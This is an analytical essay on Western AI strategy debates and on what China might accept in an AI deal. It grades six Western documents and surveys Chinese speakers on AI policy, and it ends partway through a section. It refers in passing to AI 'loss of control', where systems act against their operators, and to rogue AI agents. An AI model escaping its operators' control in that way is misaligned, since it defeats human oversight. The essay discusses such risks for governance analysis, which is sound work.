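# Chinese Views of an AI Deal and Their Place in Western AI Strategy Debates

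## Why Chinese views matter to Western AI strategy

The United States and China have the two leading AI industries, so almost any Western plan for frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) must include a claim about what the Chinese government would do. Some plans assume that Beijing would never accept limits on AI, so the West must hurry. Others assume that Beijing would welcome limits if someone offered them. This assumption often takes up a single sentence, although the rest of the plan depends on it.

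On September 8, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea of a pause in AI development, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, quotes him and disagrees. The White House had reasoned similarly in March. Its legislative framework for AI aimed to give American companies largely free rein so that they would outpace Chinese rivals, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* If Beijing would in fact accept limits, both positions lose much of their stated justification.

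An AI deal is any agreement between states that limits, monitors or coordinates the development or use of advanced AI. This covers everything from a hotline to a halt in training, and much of the disagreement about what Beijing might accept comes from treating these as one thing.

### Who takes part in the debate

The Western debate is mostly American. Its participants include cabinet members, senators, AI companies, Washington think tanks, small nonprofits that work on AI risk, and people writing on Substack and in online forums.

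The Western debate over AI strategy took its present shape around 2021. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, recounts how worry about anyone misusing advanced AI became, over roughly two years, worry about China in particular. Behind this change was some policymakers' belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would gain irreversible dominance. That belief partly drove the Biden administration's export controls, which began in October 2022 and limited sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In 2024, a widely read essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further. *The Free World Must Prevail*, in Situational Awareness, argues that the free world's survival depends on the race to AGI.

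Companies have a stake in what Washington believes about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the data firms Palantir and Scale AI promoted the idea of a race while winning large defence contracts. Chipmakers would like to sell to China. Lisa Su, who runs AMD, disagreed with Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and argued for getting American technology out into the world in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). An Anthropic strategy paper holds that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. The companies' interests don't make these claims false, but they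 are a reason to check them.

Some participants in the debate hold both hawkish and dovish positions. In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Anthropic wants to keep China behind, but it also wants a verifiable way for the industry to slow down together. Whether those aims are compatible depends largely on how Beijing would respond to being kept behind.

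### The kinds of AI deal

The least demanding deal is an incident channel, which lets each government warn the other about a dangerous AI event but obliges neither to stop building anything. At a summit in September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set one up alongside a regular dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting of that dialogue was due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) sets the two governments' announcements side by side. They match closely, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI".

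The two governments have also made promises about human control of weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions generally, though no written statement from the talks included it. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, doubts that the principle will extend much beyond nuclear weapons. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he calls them "likely a class of one" because he sees no other military capability in which both governments would willingly forgo the advantages of AI.

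Sharing testing practices requires more disclosure. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) proposes that the two countries compare how they run "red teams", the groups that try to make a model misbehave before its release. They would not share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or the prompts that draw out sensitive data. Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he expected an exchange of this kind, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

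Limits on training are a much larger step, because they would affect how fast each country's best models improve. A limit might cap the size of a training run, or it might delay the development of models above a stated level of capability, which is roughly what AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* means by "pacing". Neither government could rely on the other's word that it was complying, so AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspections of whole laboratories, so that each country would know what research the other's laboratories were doing.

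The most restrictive proposal is a verified halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Existing safe applications would stay in use, but advances in dangerous capabilities would stop until developers could proceed without the risk of catastrophe.

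The order is rough. A binding ban on autonomous weapons would be a greater sacrifice for an army than exchanging notes on testing would be for a laboratory. But the steps differ enough in kind that a government's willingness to take one is weak evidence that it would take the next. An incident channel doesn't change the gap between the two countries, whereas a cap on training could keep China in second place or, if it bound only the leader, let China catch up. McGuire makes this point about the 2024 nuclear statement, which he thinks was sensible but is not a template for anything that constrains Chinese AI development. Refusing one step is also weak evidence that a government would refuse another. Bessent could say in September that the Chinese would not pause and announce in November that they would share testing methods, without contradiction.

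### The refusal argument

The case against slowing down for the sake of a deal, or in the hope of one, has a fairly stable structure:

1. China's leaders aim to build AGI first, and do not fear it enough to stop.
2. No price on offer would move them.
3. Nobody could rely on their promise.
4. So restraint by the West hands China the lead.

McGuire writes that Beijing's priorities come mainly from the risk of falling further behind the United States, and that it treats safety talks as a way to gain access to American technology. His main evidence is the first official US–China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He adds that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that Chinese leaders have never lived through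 anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which gave Washington and Moscow a reason to bargain. He thinks an agreement that constrained China would be impossible to verify and that China would probably not keep it.

McGuire, though, thinks a deal is out of reach only so long as Beijing believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for cheating. He would tighten export controls until the American lead grows from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, and expects China to negotiate seriously after that. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent reasoned similarly in May 2026, when he told CNBC that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of the American lead. This forecast of Chinese behaviour is contestable. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials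 see a trap in any American initiative to restrict a capability. More pressure might frighten them into talks, but it might equally confirm that suspicion.

If China's leaders want to reach AGI first and no offer would change their minds, they will not sign a deal. If nobody could rely on their promise, it hardly matters whether they sign. A critic of this argument therefore has to show that some commitment could be made reliable, and also that either the leaders' ambition or their unwillingness to bargain is overstated. Much of the criticism questions the ambition, but that alone is not enough. The Wire China, for instance, finds no sign of a Chinese AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and describes a policy centred on spreading AI through the economy.

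The last step also assumes that China could overtake a United States that slowed down. *America First*, an essay on Substack, points out that the people who insist on global coordination sometimes also argue that China is in no position to take the lead. McGuire himself expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms this year, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption. The AI Futures Project adds that a purely American slowdown would slow China as well, since US companies would have less capable models for Chinese companies to draw on. However, an eight-month gap is not large, and nobody can be sure how long it would last during a real pause. Still, the United States might be able to slow down briefly or partially without losing its lead, even if China refused every deal. The refusal argument tends to leave out this possibility.

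Politicians also stretch the claim that China won't slow down if the West does. Senator Ted Cruz told an Axios audience in 2025 that beating China should come before regulating AI safety. But requiring American companies to test their models or report accidents is not a pause, and it is far from obvious that it would make the United States lose its lead. Alvin Wang Graylin went further than the evidence allows when he called the claim about China not slowing down "complete BS" on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

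### The opposite argument

Other authors conclude from Chinese officials' statements about AI that a deal is readily achievable. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is the fullest collection of such statements. In July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them. China's ambassador to the United Nations said in 2023 that mankind must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. A Chinese standards body warned in September 2026 that AI's self-accelerating development might exceed human control. MIRI interprets these statements as evidence that China has been consistently willing to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017.

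The statements are real, and several come from the top of the Chinese state. They show that the subject is open to discussion in Beijing. But in the official statements, China neither accepts a limit on training within its borders nor says what it would want in return. The only endorsement of a pause in the collection comes from a scientist, Yi Zeng, who signed an open letter. "Willingness to engage" could mean willingness to set up a channel for communicating about incidents just as well as willingness to agree to a halt, which is what MIRI's researchers want.

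Some versions of the argument rest on China's interests, which are a stronger basis. An opinion piece from the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, contends that China's leaders do not want superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) but fear they need it to compete, so Trump should offer them a deal. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party may see an uncontrolled American model as a threat to its own rule. It asks only that Washington test this opening and does not predict that China would agree. AI Frontiers predicts that China would have a "strong incentive to agree", but only if the race has first become intensely unstable and the United States has slowed down and offered mutual audits.

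China's conduct at home gives some support to these readings. Its government has issued dozens of regulatory documents on generative AI, which takes more effort than making speeches. Yet a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that the rules extend China's older internet controls and mostly don't address the technology's longer-term effects. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) found that safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but remained entangled with geopolitical competition. Both parts of that finding matter, but each side of the Western debate tends to quote only one.

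### Three questions that the debate runs together

These arguments involve three separate questions: what Chinese speakers say about AI, what they believe, and what the Chinese state would accept. The opposite argument bases its conclusion about what the state would accept on what Chinese speakers say. The refusal argument relies mostly on what they believe, which is inferred from China's behaviour.

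The 2024 Geneva talks show why it is risky to infer what Chinese officials believe, or what Beijing would accept, from what they say. According to participants who spoke to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concern about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Sullivan thinks this was more or less sincere, because Beijing did not expect AGI in the way Silicon Valley did. Daniel Remler, who was there for the State Department, doubts Chinese claims of disinterest in AGI. The delegation's response also did not mean that Beijing would reject every agreement, since Xi agreed to the statement on nuclear weapons within the year.

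*The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quiet of public discussion in China to "control, not consent", so the absence of public objections to racing is very weak evidence that people there have none.

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. Track 1.5 brings together experts and officials who attend in a private capacity, and Track 2 involves only people outside government. Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen of these less formal discussions since 2023, according to a column in the Jewish World Review. Participants may speak more freely there, which helps show what they believe, but they cannot commit the Chinese state.

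China's terms for a deal will probably become clear only when another government makes an offer. As announced, the September 2026 dialogue covers an exchange of views and an incident channel, with no mention of limits on training. The Center for American Progress had urged the American side to ask China outright whether it was open to pacing AI development. Bessent says China would never accept limits of this sort, but Trump has publicly refused them for the United States, declaring that it opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

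## What adequate representation means, and how Western strategy documents measure up

Four tests can show whether a Western document represents Chinese views adequately:

1. Presence. Does it use Chinese evidence, such as speeches, official documents, interviews or the record of what Chinese institutions have done?
2. Accuracy. Does it report that evidence correctly, including who was speaking and in what capacity?
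3. Range. Does it show that people in China disagree with one another?
4. Weight. Would its conclusion change if the Chinese evidence were different?

Weight is the hardest test to pass. A paper can quote a dozen Chinese officials and still fail if nothing they might have said would have changed its recommendation.

A paper can pass these tests without agreeing with anyone in Beijing. It passes if it reports China's calls for global governance fairly and then gives reasons for thinking them insincere, but fails if it repeats them with approval and leaves out the contrary evidence. People in Washington often equate representing a view with sharing it. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI risk with two Chinese scientists, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", and that the head of the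 American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Such criticism gives other politicians a reason to avoid similar discussions.

### Mirror imaging and its opposite

Mirror imaging means assuming that another government shares one's own aims and would reason as one would in its place. The proposal in AI Frontiers for inspecting whole laboratories is an example. Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety in the United States, reason that mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism and rogue AI agents would hurt both countries regardless of which one caused them, so each government would want to see inside the other's laboratories. They cite as precedent the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. They name no Chinese official or scholar who thinks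 Beijing would let American inspectors read a Chinese company's internal messages. Their account of China's interests is therefore an American view of what a sensible government would do, though it may still be right, since governments do respond to shared dangers.

Hawks also project American attitudes onto China. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay describes a China with the ambitions of Silicon Valley, rather than one with the fears of an American safety researcher, as Choussat and Khoja do. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, the essay predicts that the Chinese Communist Party and the US government will both "wake up" to superintelligence within a few years and devote massive resources to winning.

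The opposite error is to treat China as so alien that nothing known about other governments applies to it. A report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, comes close to this in a passage a reader quoted in the forum thread *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*. The report calls China's technology culture prone to crisis and likens the country's AI push to the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of 1958, which ended in famine. China's record of industrial accidents and censored disasters is certainly relevant to AI safety, but the comparison treats recklessness as a fixed trait of the Chinese state over nearly seventy years, so a reader would expect it whatever today's officials did. However, the report also mentions signs of "budding AI safety consciousness" in China, and it argues that countries slightly behind in a technology race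 have taken the greatest risks to catch up, which would apply to any country.

Either error makes Chinese sources seem unnecessary. Americans who assume Beijing thinks like Washington believe they can infer its views from their own, and those who assume it is beyond understanding see no point in reading what its officials write.

### How the race story took hold in Washington

The strategy documents of 2024 to 2026 drew on a view of China that had been forming in Washington since 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, American defence and technology circles noticed at once. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the moment to the space race. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI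 Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up, which one official later concluded was a sales pitch.

Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

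The race story has been used to support opposite policies. Biden's officials used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, used it to argue that Chinese systems should run on American chips, because otherwise China would build its own. Both positions are coherent. But the race story does badly on the test of weight, because when the same claim about China can justify both withholding chips and selling them, facts about China probably don't decide the policy.

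Transformer also has a point of view. Its article draws on a paper the article's author co-wrote about how the technology industry has used the race story. The magazine discloses that its main funder also funded two of the research centres that shaped Biden's policy. The article's suggestions about motives are harder to establish than its dates and quotations, which are easy to check.

Some critics think the story helps bring about the race it describes. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that presenting AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world his essay describes more likely. There is a little evidence that people in China notice such language. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, whose first line declares a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this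 made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's remark, but the effect is plausible.

### Six documents

The table below applies the four tests to six documents, three of them from before November 2025. Aschenbrenner's essay is now mainly of historical interest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from developing superintelligence, according to Duff's summary in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). Wang, who ran Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a fictional account of a race between the United States and China.

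The three later documents come from Anthropic and MIRI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) contrasts a world where democracies lead in AI with one where China is level with them. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, and a MIRI memo collects encouraging Chinese statements.

These are prominent texts, not a representative sample of Western writing, so the table can't show how common any fault is. A dash means no grade.

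| Document | Aims it gives Beijing | Presence | Accuracy | Range | Weight, including Chinese terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | To win the race to superintelligence once its leaders "wake up" | – | – | – | The case for racing depends heavily on this forecast |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | To stop rivals from building superintelligence, as other states would | – | – | – | The plan works only if Beijing responds to deterrence |
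| AI 2027 | To catch up by pooling chips and stealing an American model | Names real Chinese companies behind its fictional one | No sign of the pooling by spring 2026 | One invented company stands for the industry | China's pursuit helps to drive the arms race |
| Anthropic's paper | To lead in AI, strengthen its army and automate repression | Executives, military strategists, state media | Disputed on how fast China adopts AI | Mentions worried researchers, but treats the party as one actor | Evidence about chips supports the conclusion; no Chinese terms |
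| Scher and colleagues | "Strategic interests", left unspecified | No Chinese government or Chinese-language source among 87 references | Little to check | Treats China as one party | An equal seat and a veto for China, without evidence of what it wants |
| MIRI's memo | To coordinate on the risks of AI | Many official Chinese sources | Good, and better since July | Supportive statements only | The conclusion rests on them; no Chinese terms |

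*AI 2027* shows how a forecast can go wrong about China without misquoting anyone. In its version of 2026, China sends all its new AI chips to one giant site, which comes to hold about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, China then steals the leading American model and stays almost level. Transformer found in spring 2026 that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralise computing power. *AI 2027* is a scenario, however, and never claimed to describe current policy. It says it invented a company called "DeepCent" because it considered DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others all to have strong AGI projects and didn't want to single one out. Still, merging the companies hides any disagreements among them.

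Anthropic's paper uses a fair amount of Chinese evidence. It refers to executives at leading Chinese laboratories who fear falling further behind for lack of chips, and to military strategists who see AI as the way to catch up with the US armed forces and eventually surpass them. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

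The paper's weakness is in how Anthropic decides which Chinese sources to believe. Anthropic takes at face value a Chinese cloud company executive's claim that the effect of supplying American chips is "huge, really huge", but thinks Chinese officials and state media are "likely angling to influence US policymakers" when they suggest that export controls are futile. They may well be, but the executive wants to buy chips and so has a motive too. The paper also relies on a state-owned outlet for the claim that distillation is a "back door" on which Chinese laboratories depend. Anthropic could argue that an embarrassing admission deserves more trust than a boast, but it doesn't, and without some rule it is hard to see why it trusts one state outlet and not the others.

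The paper covers the range of Chinese views better than its argument would suggest. It acknowledges that more and more researchers in Chinese laboratories and policy circles worry about safety, but argues that practice hasn't followed, since only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Reporting a view and explaining why one considers it unimportant is a reasonable way to treat it. The paper also recommends policies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months and predicts that the lead will give Washington leverage to "incentivize cooperation from Beijing", but it doesn't consider what terms Beijing would ask for in return.

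The treaty by Scher and colleagues is harder to grade. The closest thing to a Chinese view in its reference list is a 2024 article in Science whose many co-authors include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Yet the treaty gives China much that any Chinese government would probably care about. China and the United States would be the first members of its governing council, which could amend the treaty only by consensus. China would also be free to verify American compliance by its own means.

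Other provisions would be harder for Beijing to accept. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model. It would allow cyberattacks or military strikes on prohibited projects as a last resort. It would also help informants obtain asylum abroad, and the precedents it gives seem unlikely to reassure Beijing, since they include a 1949 law on the CIA and a 1992 law that admitted Soviet weapons scientists to the United States.

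The researchers admit that neither government was worried enough to sign in mid-2025. They believe that leaders who understood the danger would find the political will. This is mirror imaging again, because it assumes that Chinese leaders with the same information would reach MIRI's conclusion. The draft is mainly meant to show that a halt is technically possible, and the researchers expect real negotiators to rewrite it. But they also write that the interests of both powers "must be accommodated", which requires finding out what those interests are.

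### How MIRI's memo selects its quotations

Unlike MIRI's treaty, its memo consists largely of Chinese statements, with footnotes citing the foreign ministry, the State Council's information office and China's mission to the United Nations, among others. Its stated method is to collect statements "demonstrating their desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". This excludes statements that point the other way, such as the Chinese delegation's complaints about export controls at Geneva in 2024. Readers also can't tell whether the quotations are typical of Chinese official writing or took a long search to find. One scientist, Yi Zeng, appears in four of the thirteen items.

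The first footnote cites the State Council's 2017 AI plan as evidence of China's willingness to engage. The same plan alarmed Washington and is also used to support claims about an AI race. A reader who sees only one of these selective uses learns little about the plan.

The memo has become more accurate. The MIRI version of July 2026 described a speech by Xi Jinping as a warning that AI could escape human control, but the passage it quoted called for measures against loss of control, which is close but not the same. By October 13 the researchers had removed that description and kept the quotation. They had also changed the founding date given for China's AI safety institute from June 2025 to February, and added a warning from a Chinese standards body.

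### The critics

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, disputes seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper. Several concern China directly, including the assumption that if Chinese models come close to American ones, China could gain the upper hand by putting them to use faster. Ding replies that China has been slow to spread similar technologies, noting that its businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate despite strong domestic providers such as Alibaba. In forthcoming work he finds that China also lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between the military and industry.

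Anthropic also claims that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, the party would have had first access to it. Ding sees some merit in this, because Chinese rules require companies to report software vulnerabilities to the government, but he notes that the rules are vague about who must report and how serious a flaw must be to require a report. He also doubts that the world is dividing into an American AI system and a Chinese one, because the American start-up Perplexity has offered its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

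Ding's other objections are about the pace of AI. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and believes an army could field a new capability within weeks. Ding's historical research suggests that such changes take decades. Electricity changed armies slowly, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, export controls give China time to build its own chip industry. Ding adds that tighter controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants. He thinks the controls may be worth this loss, but that the company should acknowledge it.

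One of Ding's readers objected that he doesn't take seriously the possibility of AI improving itself very quickly, which seems fair. His main reply is an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product with AI-written code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up that code. This is weak evidence for forecasting how fast whole economies will change. His points about Chinese institutions hold up better because they depend less on how fast AI improves. But Ding mostly corrects Anthropic's account of what China can do, and says little about what China's leaders believe or would accept.

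Western safety advocates make a different kind of mistake. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would enforce it. A red-team exercise, which looks for ways a plan could fail, tested the proposal against Chinese politics and found that China has no such regulator and is unlikely to get one. In 2020, for example, China's securities regulator stopped Ant Group's stock-market listing at the last minute, under pressure from above, after the company's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulation.

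Local governments would be another obstacle. When Beijing began a campaign against air pollution in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors. Local officials might shield a prized AI laboratory in the same way.

The exercise was a short project that drew on examples from other industries, so it shows how enforcement might fail but not how likely failure is. Its remedies are the more interesting part. China's civil nuclear industry also lacks an independent regulator, yet it accepts international inspections and has a fairly good record. Party committees already sit inside Chinese technology companies and could enforce safety rules if the leadership wanted them to. A treaty that relied on competent central inspection without requiring independent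 regulators would suit China better. ControlAI's mistake was to assume Western institutions, a form of mirror imaging that doesn't require any claim about Chinese intentions.

Contributors to effective altruism forums, where much of the writing on AI risk appears, have been asking for better knowledge of China for some time. *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* suggests that Aschenbrenner may have based his picture of the Chinese Communist Party on the Soviet Union, though its author admits to having no expertise on China and to knowing Aschenbrenner's views only from summaries. One person who replied had spent a decade in China and had lost count of the confident but inaccurate claims people made about it. They doubted that anyone could judge such claims well without something like an undergraduate degree in Chinese studies. If that is right, most people who write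 about AI strategy, and most of their critics, cannot judge them well.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the hawkish view can rightly answer that they read Chinese sources too. Anthropic quotes Chinese executives and cites military strategists. Chris McGuire bases his doubts about arms control partly on what Chinese strategists write about it. The Chinese government itself set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Reading more about China also doesn't necessarily make people less hawkish. The forum reader who recommended the Center for a New American Security's report had become more worried after reading it.

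So the charge that hawks ignore China is too simple. Anthropic does much better on presence than the draft treaty, even though the treaty is a proposal for an agreement with Beijing. Hawkish documents do worse on range and weight. They tend to use Chinese sources to show that Beijing is ambitious and that chips matter, without addressing whether an ambitious government might still accept some limits. MIRI's memo also stops where it suits its argument, after showing that Chinese leaders talk about danger.

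### Whether the knowledge is missing or unused

A great deal of specialist work exists, much of it free and in English. Stanford University's DigiChina project translates Chinese technology policy. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study how Beijing makes its AI rules. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, publishes interviews with Chinese scientists about safety. ChinAI has reached 360 issues and has a searchable archive.

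MIRI's memo cites DigiChina, Carnegie and Concordia AI. The draft treaty, which MIRI published some months earlier, lists none of them among its references. Knowledge of Chinese public statements was therefore available, but the draft treaty didn't use it. Specialists like those Transformer interviewed could also have corrected much of the race story, but their knowledge wasn't used either.

Other knowledge is missing. Specialists on Chinese AI policy have mostly described how China governs AI at home, and few have studied how a particular treaty would work there. Top-level decisions are opaque even to people who read Chinese every day. The table's last column is so bare partly because authors didn't ask about China's terms for a deal, but specialists could have given them only limited answers. Translation can't reveal what Beijing would accept if its leaders haven't decided or haven't told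 anyone.

### Chinese readers of Western safety writing

Chinese readers seem to pay closer attention to Western writing on AI strategy than the West pays to Chinese views. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical at the Centre for the Governance of AI, collected 61 items from mainland Chinese media about four Western essays: *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy*, *AI 2027*, and Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. He estimates that coverage of *AI 2027* and of Amodei's essay reached more than a million readers each, and that coverage of the other two reached hundreds of thousands each. Discussions of Amodei's essay on Zhihu, a large question-and-answer site, drew nearly 280,000 views. All four essays appear to be freely accessible in mainland China.

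This is an impressive presence, and it is hard to think of four Chinese essays on AI strategy with a comparable audience in the West. The coverage is also accurate, with the large exception that most of it omits competition between the United States and China, which is central to all four essays. Only 43 percent of the items mentioned it, and only 18 percent of those on Amodei's essay did. One translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Duff thinks that editors and contributors probably made these cuts themselves, out of caution and because their readers care more about technology than geopolitics. He sees no sign of instructions from the state.

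Duff describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic, and infers that Western writers can influence how people in China think about AI risk. His numbers are better evidence for the description than for the inference. He classed 85 percent of the items as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essays, so they don't show agreement. Readers of technology news also aren't the leaders who set policy, and state-affiliated outlets and think tanks took up only three of the essays, and those only slightly. Duff points to Matt Sheehan's research, which suggests that Chinese academics and journalists do pass foreign debates on to regulators. Some influence is therefore likely, but nobody has shown that these essays changed a decision in Beijing.

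The cuts also leave Chinese readers knowing much more about prominent Americans' fear of losing control of AI than about many of the same people's fear of China. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. That omission would have made it harder for readers to understand why Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China.

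## Who speaks for China, and how freely

Western authors who report "the Chinese view" of AI may be quoting Xi Jinping, a regulator, a retired diplomat or a computer scientist. Few of these people can make policy decisions, and the ones who are easiest to meet abroad often have the least authority.

Specialists differ on how many people in China have a real say in AI policy. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025), a report for the Dutch research centre LeidenAsiaCentre, describes AI policy as the outcome of rivalry among ministries, local governments, companies and academics. Wang, a human rights researcher, grants that experts may advise and citizens may complain, but says neither can put independent pressure on the state. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since ministries and experts debate how to regulate AI but the Communist Party sets the limits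 of that debate.

### Six groups of speakers

The Party leadership sets the direction of policy, mainly through the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group of leaders around Xi. Qiao-Franco and van Beek find that the leadership doesn't seem to intervene in the details of AI rules. It addresses officials through Party decisions and Politburo study sessions, and foreigners through speeches such as Xi's at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, his first appearance there, as ul Khaliq (2026) reported in *China's Xi calls for 'secure, controllable' AI as competition with US grows*. These statements carry the most authority in China, but they can be vague. In July 2024 a Party plenum called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" without saying which risks it had in mind, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their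 Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study.

Ministries and regulators turn that direction into rules. The State Council, China's cabinet, publishes broad plans that Qiao-Franco and van Beek call "wish lists", and the bodies beneath it write the regulations that carry fines. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online content, favours tighter control, but the industry and science ministries usually want looser rules. All three speak mainly to Chinese companies and local officials, while the Foreign Ministry speaks to the rest of the world. When reporters asked in September 2026 about warnings from American AI researchers, the ministry's spokesman called for stronger safeguards and a leading role for the United Nations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Officials are unlikely to contradict the leadership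 in public, so outsiders learn more about disagreements between ministries from their rules than from their speeches.

State-linked think tanks and laboratories test models, help to draft standards and advise the ministries. Several also meet foreign experts in Track 2 talks. Their language can be very close to the government's. In April 2026, 16 scientific societies issued a joint statement opposing "technological hegemony" and exclusive "small circles", according to People's Daily's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. The Foreign Ministry had condemned "exclusive blocs" in much the same terms in 2022, so the statement is weak evidence of what the societies' members think. But it did respond to a real grievance, because a leading AI conference had recently cited an American sanctions list and barred some Chinese scholars from submitting papers.

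Senior scientists who advise the state seem freer to speak. Some of the most eminent have warned officials, students and foreign colleagues about catastrophic risks from AI. But they have no power to make decisions outside their own institutions.

Companies choose what to build, and their staff sit on committees that write technical standards, but the government stays closely involved. In December 2024, 17 companies signed safety pledges through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. A former vice minister of industry chairs the alliance's strategic committee, and a serving ministry official attended its meeting in February 2026, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*. Founders rarely talk about what AI is for, and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely gives interviews. Wang attributes this caution to experience. The authorities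 recently barred executives of the start-up Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta, and then blocked the sale.

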